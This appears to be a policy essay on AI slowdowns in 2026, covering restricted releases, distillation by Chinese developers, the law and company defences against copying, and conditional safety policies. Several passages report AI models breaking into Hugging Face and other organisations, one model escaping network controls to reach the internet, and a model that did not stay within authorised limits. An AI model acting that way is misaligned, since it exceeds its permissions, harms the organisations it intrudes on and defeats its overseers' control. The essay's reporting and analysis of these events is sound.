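A company can also release a new model only to selected users. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. The public got a comparable model, Fable 5, on 9 June. The Trump administration then took Fable offline temporarily, and according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), the administration was still debating in late June how to release Anthropic's newest models.

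If restricted access prevents copying, China's usual lag of about seven months should run from the public release. China would then match Mythos in January 2027 or later, compared with November 2026 if the lag ran from April. By December, China had not yet matched it, and ChinaTalk cites a forecast from the think tank IAPS that it would do so in February 2027. This timing is consistent with restricted access slowing copying, but Mythos was also an unusually large advance, and restrictions on chips and distillation tightened in the same months, which could also explain the delay.

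The obvious weakness of holding back releases is that a model's responses can leak. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has learned from a model's responses, the others can distil that developer's model. A single careless customer could be enough to start this chain of copying. ChinaTalk reports that some of the "transfer stations" that resell access to Claude in China also sell their users' prompts and outputs as training data. Still, a company can watch a few hundred known customers much more closely than the public, and copying a broad range of skills takes millions of exchanges.

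Restricting access by nationality is a crude way to prevent leaks. Thorbecke describes how the US government abruptly cut off all foreign nationals, including some of Anthropic's own staff, from the company's top models and soon reversed the decision.

Vetted access also answers part of the objection that delayed releases delay defence. A bank or a software company can use a strong hacking model to find and fix its own flaws before attackers have anything similar. In the six-month example, China matches the first withheld model about nine months after the Americans finish it. Vetted defenders could have all nine months to prepare, if nothing leaked. Organisations without vetted access, such as small hospitals, would get the model on release day and have only the last three.

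In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues object to holding back useful technology at all, and they want any slowdown in the spread of existing AI to be minimal. If a slowdown becomes necessary, they would move resources from the riskiest research into safety work and wider use. This proposal resembles the AI Futures Project's computing minimums.

Outside scrutiny is harder to replace. Researchers who never touch a model can't discover what its developer missed, and the public may not notice how fast AI is improving. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi discusses a report on Anthropic by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. The report found that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The blogger notes that someone who saw only the public models could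 argue that there had been one jump, at Mythos, and no other change of pace. Holding back releases for six months would put the public's information another six months out of date.

METR could see the internal models because Anthropic gave it access, and OpenAI has since agreed to some form of embedded evaluators. Such access is the best available substitute for release, but it is incomplete. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report, including some of the findings that had most informed the report's conclusions about risk.

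OpenAI has also proposed a number that companies could publish without releasing anything, as thezvi, in *AI #197*, reports. It is the perplexity of their base models, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so lower perplexity means a better base model. Regulators could use perplexity to check whether a company was slowing down, but it wouldn't measure any gains from later RL.

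## Terms of service, law and technical limits on copying

American AI companies forbid competitors to train on their models' outputs, and in the autumn of 2026 they began enforcing that ban much more strictly. If they succeed, the United States could lengthen its lead over Chinese developers while its companies keep improving their models and selling access to them. However, most of the restrictions come from individual companies and apply to American rivals too.

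### What the terms forbid

According to The Straits Times, OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict training a competing system without permission. Google has similar restrictions. All three companies reported large distillation campaigns in early 2026, and each concluded that the campaigns had broken its terms, according to Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Toner leads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

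These restrictions depend on how a customer intends to use the outputs. Academics often distil commercial models for research, and Toner says people largely accept this as long as the result won't compete commercially with the original. But a company can't tell a customer's purpose from a request, and it isn't obvious whether a free model from a university competes with a paid one.

Anthropic also doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*. This rule is simpler because enforcing it requires knowing who is behind an account, but not what they do with the answers. Anthropic accused the companies behind the February campaigns of breaking these "regional access restrictions" as well as its terms of service.

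Terms of service bind the people who accept them. If a customer breaks the terms, the company can close the account or sue for damages. Closing accounts is quick. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* (in French) reports that Anthropic has closed tens of thousands, some less than two hours after a copying campaign began. Suing is much harder when the account belongs to a reseller, and the developer that trains on the outputs may never have accepted the terms.

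Many open-weight models have licences that allow distillation, which the American companies' terms forbid. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, counts distillation from an open model as authorised if the model has a permissive licence. Other developers withhold permission. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, lets customers filter for models whose developers allow distillation, but CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out that the filter is optional. A ban in an open-weight licence would be especially hard to enforce, because anyone with the weights can collect outputs on their own computers, where the developer has no logs to check.

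### Which laws might apply

A Reuters article carried by The Straits Times says that distillation is not illegal. *License to Distill*, by the investment firm Variant, interprets Anthropic as claiming that it is illegal for a competitor to distil its models, and examines that claim. Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate the training from how the developer got the outputs. No general law forbids training one model on another's answers, but using false accounts to get those answers may break several laws.

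Breach of contract is the most direct legal claim. To win damages, though, an American company would have to show who broke the agreement and how much money it lost as a result. It would then have to collect from a company that may have no assets in the United States.

Copyright gives Anthropic less protection against copying than its terms of service do. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that a work needs a human author to qualify for American copyright, and no person writes Claude's answers. A customer who heavily edits an answer might own the copyright in the edited version, but that doesn't help Anthropic.

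A trade secret claim looks more promising. Toner says distillation could count as acquiring trade secrets "by improper means" to the extent that it lets a developer recreate a competitor's training data. Under American law, improper means include misrepresentation but not reverse engineering, so the false accounts would matter a great deal. The company would also have to show that it kept the information secret, which is easier to argue for a hidden reasoning trace than for an answer it sold to a customer.

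American law also punishes fraud and unauthorised access to computers. According to CNAS, using fraudulent credentials may amount to wire fraud and may violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and selling them may be a crime in many countries. The Supreme Court narrowed that act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that a person who is entitled to see information doesn't break the relevant part of the act by looking at it for a bad reason. A customer who opens a genuine account and then trains a competing model on the answers may therefore have broken a contract without committing a computer crime.

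Neither Toner nor CNAS cites a court ruling on distillation, and the cases they do cite are about theft. Toner mentions Linwei Ding, who took confidential files from Google while he worked there. His conviction in January 2026 was the first under the Economic Espionage Act to involve AI. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models, which customers had used to make sexual deepfakes. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom.

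The second case shows roughly what a lawsuit over distillation would involve. An American judge can order American companies to stop serving a reseller, but has little power over a reseller in a country that won't cooperate. The law is more useful against the resellers' payment processors and hosts, and against any developer that wants to do business in America. Legal action alone is unlikely to add months to the lead.

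### Washington's response

On 22 April 2026, the day Toner testified, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283). In a memorandum the next day, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy accused foreign entities, most of them in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. The office committed the government to sharing information with American companies and previewed steps to hold the foreign entities accountable.

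H.R. 8283 would have the State Department regularly assess distillation campaigns and publish a list of those responsible. It would authorise sanctions against them and require officials to decide whether each belongs on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology.

However, CNAS explains that the Commerce Department doesn't treat access to a model through an API as an item it controls, so an American company may still be allowed to answer requests from a company on the Entity List. The department listed Z.ai in January 2025 for other reasons, and Anthropic says Z.ai still tried to distil Claude afterwards, while building GLM-5.3. A second bill, the Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683), would close the gap in the rules by letting the department regulate remote access. Both bills will lapse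 if they haven't become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

CNAS wants the president to act sooner under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows him to restrict dealings with foreigners once he has declared a national emergency. He would first impose full financial sanctions on the resellers and forbid American companies to provide AI services to the Chinese developers. If the developers continued, he would extend the financial sanctions to them.

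Forbidding sales to the developers would change little, because Anthropic already refuses to sell to them. Financial sanctions would hurt them more. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer their cloud customers models from companies that Anthropic has accused of copying, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Full sanctions would probably end those offerings, and banks outside the United States might also stop serving the developers.

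The administration has threatened such measures. On 23 July, Bessent wrote that when Chinese firms' covert distillation amounts to theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the administration had listed nobody over distillation and had no comprehensive policy on it. When Reuters asked the Commerce Department about distillation on 17 November, the department pointed to earlier statements, including Bessent's. The new restrictions it had announced the day before were on chips.

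### China's position and the summits

At the Chengdu talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, and the government encourages it at home. In January 2026, eight government agencies published a plan for AI in manufacturing that supports distillation for industrial uses, and Shanghai and Shenzhen have promoted ways to reduce the computing power that AI needs. The Straits Times reports that Chinese government documents contain no instruction for companies to distil American models. According to a person familiar with the discussions, Chinese developers have asked the industry ministry how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection. Their question suggests they doubt the government would defend everything they did.

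Many Chinese researchers also see a double standard. According to the Hindustan Times, few think it is wrong to train on American models, because American companies built those models on text they took freely from the internet.

An American company that defends its own training by saying that a model may learn from other people's writing can't easily claim that learning from Claude's writing is theft. This is a fair ethical point, and it has some legal force too. The company can still object to false accounts and broken agreements, but some of the websites and publishers whose text it used also had terms of service, so even that argument needs care. The American case is stronger when it is about deception than when it treats a model's answers as property.

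Trump and Xi Jinping have discussed AI at two summits this autumn without announcing anything about distillation. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again on 19 November, around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. China's account of that meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

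The most specific result was the two leaders' agreement, as Bessent described it, that a human should always take part in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He said this was unrelated to the competition between the two countries, and that American companies needed to keep their lead.

Sanctions over distillation would also endanger the trade truce. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after the November chip rule, and its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expected the chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal to test relations. An administration that wants the minerals has a reason not to impose the sanctions.

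### What the companies' defences do

Most of the work of limiting copying therefore falls to the companies. They hide their models' reasoning, look for suspicious patterns of use and warn one another about what they find.

Anthropic has published the most about its defences, which the Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* groups into three kinds. Anthropic controls how reasoning data can move between accounts, and it uses a classifier (a program that sorts requests) to block attempts to extract that reasoning. It also limits persistent offenders through bans, usage caps and, since 24 September, charges for some of the requests it refuses to answer, which make repeated attempts expensive. OpenAI says it disrupted an effort to extract its models' protected reasoning and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot, according to VOA.

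In October Anthropic said early evidence suggested that its methods had reduced the data distillers harvest by 90–99%. This figure probably overstates the fall in copying. The Straits Times quotes Anthropic as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer "reasoning tokens", so the figure seems to refer to hidden reasoning. A follower can still learn from Claude's final answers and from the commands it sends as a coding agent.

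The fall in data also starts from a very high level. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report contained between 150 and 400 billion tokens, according to CNAS. The campaigns Anthropic reported in September had more than ten times as many exchanges. If those were of similar length, 1% of them would still contain at least 15 billion tokens, more than twice as much as DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models. Copying a model from late 2026 surely takes more data than that, but a 99% fall in data would not necessarily reduce what a follower learns by as much.

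Outsiders can't check the figure. Clubic notes that it rests on Anthropic's internal evaluations, and that Anthropic admits it doesn't know how long the defences will hold against new methods. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects, so measured extraction would fall whether the defences worked or distillers found a way to avoid detection.

Anthropic's defences also don't protect other companies' models. Moonshot has reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's models since Anthropic and OpenAI shut it out, so how easily a copier can get routine training data may depend more on the least protected good model than on the best protected one. Anthropic says that solving the problem will take cooperation between model developers and the cloud companies that run their models.

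That cooperation faces legal obstacles. American companies already share some information about distillation under a 2015 cybersecurity law, but Toner has heard in private conversations that their lawyers advise them to limit this sharing for fear of antitrust suits. She and CNAS both want the Justice Department to say clearly that companies may work together to defend against distillation. CNAS also wants the government to clarify the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what a company can disclose about its customers.

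Privacy promises can also make copying harder to detect. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, for example, Amazon guarantees that it won't show the customer's requests or the model's replies to Anthropic. Businesses value that guarantee, but it may leave Anthropic with no way to see distillation that happens there.

CNAS suggests that companies share coded fingerprints of suspicious requests, so that two companies could recognize the same campaign without revealing what any customer wrote. Social media companies already use a similar system to remove terrorist material. The Frontier Model Forum could run it, but xAI was not a member when CNAS published its proposal in June. Followers could still have learned from any developer that stayed outside.

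### Who pays for the defences

Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, and the Hindustan Times puts the possible cost at 5–7% of its revenue. A company with a large lead over its American rivals could absorb that loss more easily than one whose customers might soon switch to OpenAI.

Technical limits on copying also affect honest customers. Anthropic says its system wrongly blocks fewer than one legitimate request in a thousand, but a coding agent can make hundreds of requests in a single task. If the rate were exactly one in a thousand and the errors fell at random, an agent that made 300 requests would have a 26% chance of at least one wrongful block. In practice the errors probably fall mostly on people whose work looks like distillation, so most programmers would see almost none and some researchers would see many.

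Those researchers have reason to worry. The Frontier Model Forum says that every method of distillation it describes also has harmless uses, such as asking one model to grade another's answers. A scientist who studies how models reason may send requests that look just like a distiller's. Some developers have also had to rewrite their software to fit Anthropic's new rules on conversations and reasoning traces.

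Restrictions on copying can also affect Western developers of open models. CNAS proposes sanctions only against foreign adversaries, to avoid affecting legitimate research, but the companies' own terms have no such limit. The American open model Olmo 3 was trained partly on outputs from Alibaba's QwQ. If American companies close off their outputs and Chinese ones keep publishing weights under permissive licences, American universities will have good reason to use Chinese models' outputs instead. Exemptions for approved researchers would help, though a developer that publishes a model's weights can't stop a competitor from distilling it.

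Toner advises Congress against measures aimed only at distillation. She thinks it is unclear how much distillation matters or how feasible it is to prevent, and worries that trying to prevent it would divert companies' effort from detecting Chinese cyberattacks. She also points to other leaks, such as the four terabytes of data that hackers took in April 2026 from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. Her advice is sound for legislation but less persuasive as a reason for companies to do nothing, since shared warnings and better monitoring also help against other kinds of misuse.

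### How many months success might add

Blocking copying doesn't take anything away from followers that they have already learned. It slows their later progress, so the lead grows gradually. The gap model, in which a follower copies faster the further behind it is, shows how gradually. Let r be the share of copying that the restrictions stop. If the leader keeps its normal speed, then each month:

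change in lead = 1 − a − (1 − r) × c × g

If the present lead (g) is seven months and the follower's unaided speed (a) is 0.6, copying supplies the other 0.4 of the follower's speed. If the restrictions halve the rate of copying (c), the lead at first grows by 0.2 months per month. Its growth then slows because a bigger gap leaves more to copy.

The last column of the table shows how long the leader could pause before the follower caught up, if the leader paused after one year and the restrictions stayed in force.

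| Share of copying stopped | Lead after one year | Lead after two years | Longest pause, starting after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 | 8.9 |
| A quarter | 7.9 | 8.5 | 10.5 |
| Half | 9.0 | 10.5 | 12.5 |
| Three quarters | 10.3 | 13.1 | 15.4 |

Defences like Anthropic's could plausibly remove between a quarter and a half of the benefit followers get from copying. They mostly protect hidden reasoning, so followers can still use visible outputs, other companies' models, published papers and data they have already saved. That would lengthen the lead by one to two months over a year. If China's unaided speed is anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, the range widens to between half a month and three months.

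The Institute for Progress's figures, which treat distillation as equivalent to having four times the computing power, lead to a similar result. If restrictions reduced that multiple to three, the lead would eventually grow by 1.3 months, and if they reduced it to two, by 3.25 months. Stopping distillation completely would add 6.5 months, but no defence is likely to do that while companies still sell access.

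These are averages over many skills. Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects that the benefits of distillation are "very jagged", because a developer gains most in areas where it has not yet built its own full training process. Restrictions would therefore hurt followers badly in some skills and hardly at all in others.

Restricting copying helps more if the leader also intends to slow down. In the table, stopping half of all copying for a year adds two months to the lead but 3.6 months to the longest pause, because the follower also catches up more slowly once the pause begins. Defences against distillation therefore make a slowdown easier, even if people support them only to keep America ahead.

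The calculation assumes that followers don't react. They probably will, and the Hindustan Times suggests that American companies may come to regret pushing Chinese developers to reach the frontier on their own. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University warned in 2024 that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. If the restrictions raised China's unaided speed from 0.6 to 0.7, half of the initial monthly gain would disappear. At 0.8, all of it would disappear, and if America worked at three quarters of its normal speed, it would eventually lose a lead it could otherwise have kept indefinitely.

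## When the leader is one company with rivals close behind

The leader here is a single American company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and the followers are the other American developers. The reply that followers would slow down too is much weaker in this case, because the nearest followers are only weeks behind and have plenty of chips and researchers of their own. If one company stops, the rest can still learn from each other.

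### Weeks instead of months

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the next longest lead, at a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model held it for about seven weeks.

The table shows how long each of five leading models stood before another company matched it, based on the scores and release dates that Epoch AI had published by mid-June 2026. This is a more useful measure of a developer's lead than a model's time at the top, because companies also replace their own models. In Epoch AI's data, for example, GPT-5.5 Pro took over from another OpenAI model.

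| Leading model | Released | Score | Matched by another American company | Matched by a Chinese company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | after 15 weeks | after 35 weeks |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | 153.4 | after 3 weeks | after 26 weeks |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | 154.7 | after 8 weeks | not by mid-June |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | 157.9 | after 12 weeks | not by mid-June |
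| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 23 April 2026 | 161.3 | after 7 weeks | not by mid-June |

Another American company takes a median of eight weeks to match the leading company, so the leader is about two months ahead of its nearest rival. The United States has a longer lead over China, of six to nine months.

These figures are rough. Claude Fable 5 counts as matching GPT-5.5 Pro despite scoring 0.3 points lower, and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max counts as matching Gemini 3 Pro despite scoring 0.2 points lower, because all four models have uncertainty intervals more than nine points wide. The table leaves out Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected customers could use. If scaling01's estimate of 161 points is right, Mythos overtook GPT-5.4 Pro after less than five weeks, and GPT-5.5 Pro matched Mythos 16 days later.

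With a lead this short, the amount that followers copy hardly matters. In the gap model, a rival that copied nothing would catch up eight weeks into a full pause. It would take about nine weeks if its unaided speed were 0.8, and only 11 if it were 0.5.

The true figure for American rivals is probably above 0.8. They copy one another, but if OpenAI paused, Google would lose only one source and could still learn from Anthropic.

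A pause by one company therefore gives the rest of the world very little extra time. If OpenAI had an eight-week lead and stopped for six months, a rival would reach OpenAI's level after about eight weeks and carry on from there. The pause would delay the best models by about eight weeks, however much longer it lasted.

A company can still make its own systems safer by pausing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July belonged to OpenAI, and OpenAI could reduce the chance of a repeat without anyone else's cooperation.

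Rapid turnover at the top also makes losing first place less serious. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led for only three weeks, and Google is still a leading developer. A company that fell two months behind during a pause would be where its rivals have been for most of the past two years. Falling behind will matter more if AI soon starts to improve itself so quickly that a small lead becomes permanent.

### How companies have written rivals into their safety policies

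Leading developers publish policies on what they will do as their models become more dangerous. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to keeping the risk from its models acceptably low, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, withdrew that commitment.

Anthropic's reason is the same one people give for not slowing the whole country. It argues that if a careful developer paused and the others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes that this hasn't happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

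GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a second reason. Under the old policy, a model that crossed a danger threshold would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic therefore had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one, which could have given a misleading picture of the risk.

The new policy makes Anthropic's promises to delay depend on its competitors. The promises apply to "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defines roughly as models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

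- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release until it has one, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safety, and will delay if it has to.

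Neither promise covers a competitor that is close behind and careless, which is the case Anthropic was worried about. Anthropic also says it will make a significant effort to copy a better safeguard that a competitor has adopted, if it can do so at similar cost, but that it won't necessarily delay anything.

If the promise to delay while ahead had been in force since early 2024, it would rarely have applied to any company. It sets no length for a significant lead, but eight weeks probably wouldn't count, since a rival that close would "soon" have a similar model. The rule resembles the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader has less room for safety as its lead shrinks.

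In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will release a model whenever it convinces itself that the benefits exceed the risks. He still prefers this to breaking the old commitments silently. A promise that the company would abandon under pressure would also have misled anyone who relied on it.

Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate. By July, in version 3.4, it was saying that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases its promises don't cover. Outsiders can't hold the company to that statement, but it makes it easier for staff to argue for a pause.

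Under a clause added to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce it publicly. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

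Fortune (2025) reports criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks. The obvious worry is that one careless release allows every other developer to be less careful. OpenAI's conditions limit this, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them. If several companies had such a clause, the least careful developer's safeguards would become the minimum, and the other companies would stay somewhere above that level.

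The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* presents its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, but says that Google's own adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. This is vaguer than the other two policies because it doesn't specify what event would lead Google to loosen the safeguards or what step Google would take before doing so.

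Conditional promises can also help. If every leading developer promised, as Anthropic has, to match careful competitors, each would have a reason to be careful once it was confident the others were. But if any of them doubted the others, all could carry on as before without breaking their word. So the outcome would depend on how well the companies could see what their rivals were doing.

### What the slowdowns of 2026 cost

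Both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work in 2026 without an agreement to do so. In August OpenAI paused its largest planned RL run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). One reason was the break-in at Hugging Face. Another, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), was that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability.

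OpenAI also paused RL for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. In a September post, *Path to Astra*, it said it had restarted the large run on 28 August.

The September pause was broader. On 20 September a model in training got around OpenAI's network controls and reached the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (in Chinese).

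OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Delaying the release did not by itself stop OpenAI from improving its models.

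Anthropic's slowdown was narrower. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks.

Eleven days is about a fifth of an eight-week lead. Adding the two weeks in August makes 25 days, which is nearly half of that lead, or about an eighth of a seven-month national lead. But OpenAI did not stop all its work in August, so it must have lost less than 25 days of progress from the two pauses together.

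OpenAI's new safeguards may set it back by as much as the pauses did. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that its new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. Suppose this applies to all the computing power that OpenAI uses for development. If each doubling of computing power is worth 3.25 months, the Institute for Progress's estimate, the cost is:

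3.25 × log₂(1.2) = 0.86 months

That is a one-time loss of about 26 days, but OpenAI can't recover it while it continues the monitoring and its rivals do none. If its rivals adopted similar monitoring, none of the companies would fall behind the others because of it.

The visible damage to OpenAI was small. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its large training run, and its *Safety* page lists the release of GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. In late November it published measurements of models up to GPT-6.2, so development had continued beyond the model it shelved.

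OpenAI lost first place on one ranking in September, but its pause that month can't have been the reason. Early in the month, OpenAI's Astra shared the top of Artificial Analysis's index with Claude Fable 5.1. By the end of the month, Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead of both. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the pause began, so it must have finished most of the work before the pause.

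OpenAI's revenue shows no damage from the pauses so far. At the end of September, Axios reported from unnamed sources that the company's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion, compared with the $40 billion or more reported in mid-August. The jump is so large that the two figures may not measure the same thing. Even if they do, customers in September were paying for models OpenAI had built before the pauses.

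OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. OpenAI is in the best position to know, but it also has a motive to emphasise the disadvantage, because in the same post it asks for shared standards that its rivals would have to meet.

None of this shows what a developer would lose in a six-month pause. An engineer can fill 11 days with analysis and planning that needed doing anyway, but would run out of such work long before six months. Customers will wait a few weeks for a better model without moving to a competitor, but they might not wait six months. Staff who want to work on the most advanced models might also leave during a long pause, and the one in September was too short for anyone to do so.

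The effects also take time to appear. If a better model takes three months to train, a delay in late September affects a release around the end of the year. By December the effect of the September pause might only just be visible, and an outsider would struggle to tell it apart from that of shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

The August evidence is also weaker because Anthropic slowed some of its own work that summer. If two rivals both slow down, neither falls far behind the other, so their rankings can't show what either would have lost by slowing alone. The episode is better evidence about a joint slowdown than about a unilateral one, although it was brief and unplanned.

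### How much time a joint slowdown could buy

If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all stopped at once, none of them would fall behind the other two. They could stay stopped until a developer outside the group caught up, and that developer would not necessarily be Chinese.

In Epoch AI's data, Meta's Muse Spark scored 154.6 when it came out in April 2026, a score OpenAI had first passed four months earlier. A version of xAI's Grok released the same month was about eight months behind. Meta and xAI have released newer models since, so these gaps may have changed. On these figures, the three leading companies could pause for about four months before Meta caught up, if Meta kept its normal speed. If Meta and xAI joined the pause, China would be the closest rival, and the United States could pause for about nine months.

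Every member of such a group would gain by cheating. If they all agreed to work at half speed for six months and one secretly carried on at full speed, it would end up three months ahead of the others, a longer lead than most models have had since GPT-4. Each company therefore needs to know that the others are keeping to the deal, and to find out quickly if they aren't.

Amodei's essay on pacing proposes three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and then cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Evaluators don't slow development by themselves, but they could help with pacing because a rival might believe them when it wouldn't believe the company.

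The companies would also need to agree on what to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, has proposed perplexity, which measures how badly a base model predicts text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he published some of OpenAI's internal figures as a first step. He acknowledges that this shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but thinks shared safety measures are urgent enough to justify it.

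Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would agree on limits tied to perplexity and keep to them until safety tools caught up. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that the logarithm of OpenAI's perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 as its models became good at maths and hacking. The difference between an early chatbot and a model dangerously good at hacking is about 0.2, so a useful limit would have to be precise to a few hundredths. Pachocki hasn't proposed a first limit or a date.

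Microsoft's head of AI objects that different companies' scores aren't directly comparable. Models split text into tokens in different ways, and a model with longer tokens has to predict more text with each one. Companies could correct for this by averaging over characters, but they would also have to test on the same text and make sure nobody had trained on it. Researchers at Google DeepMind make the separate point that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

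A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) isn't sure that perplexity is exactly the right measure for pacing but considers it much better than computing power alone. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A cap on chips wouldn't account for those gains, while perplexity would reflect the ones that improve base models.

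Publishing such figures could also lead companies to take more risks, because they would see how close their rivals were. The race models described earlier suggest that this happens mainly when a small advantage decides the race, so the effect would depend on whether the companies think they are competing for customers or for a permanent lead.

The White House accord of 29 September is the closest the companies have come to a joint commitment so far. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, so it includes the two American developers that would limit a pause by the other three. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, and those measures wouldn't make anyone slow down. But if the companies later agreed to limit development, an auditor who already had access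 could check that they complied.

### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

David Sacks has challenged the idea that AI companies need government approval to slow down. He is right that a company acting alone doesn't need it. But the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by three rivals to improve their products more slowly looks like such an agreement.

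In 1969 the Justice Department sued the large American car makers and their trade association, accusing them of agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls. They settled the same year. That agreement was harmful and one between AI developers to pause for safety might be beneficial, but courts have been reluctant to draw that distinction. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that competitors can't justify an agreement by claiming that competition is dangerous.

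Companies can usually share safety research or adopt the same testing standard legally, especially if the standard doesn't limit what they sell. Each can also decide on its own to slow down after seeing a rival do so, as long as they haven't agreed on it. Anthropic's conditional promises take this form. It is riskier for one chief executive to publicly propose a slower pace and another to publicly accept, because a court could treat the exchange as evidence of an agreement.

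Companies already limit what they share about distillation for fear of antitrust suits. They would have far more reason to worry about an agreement on the pace of development.

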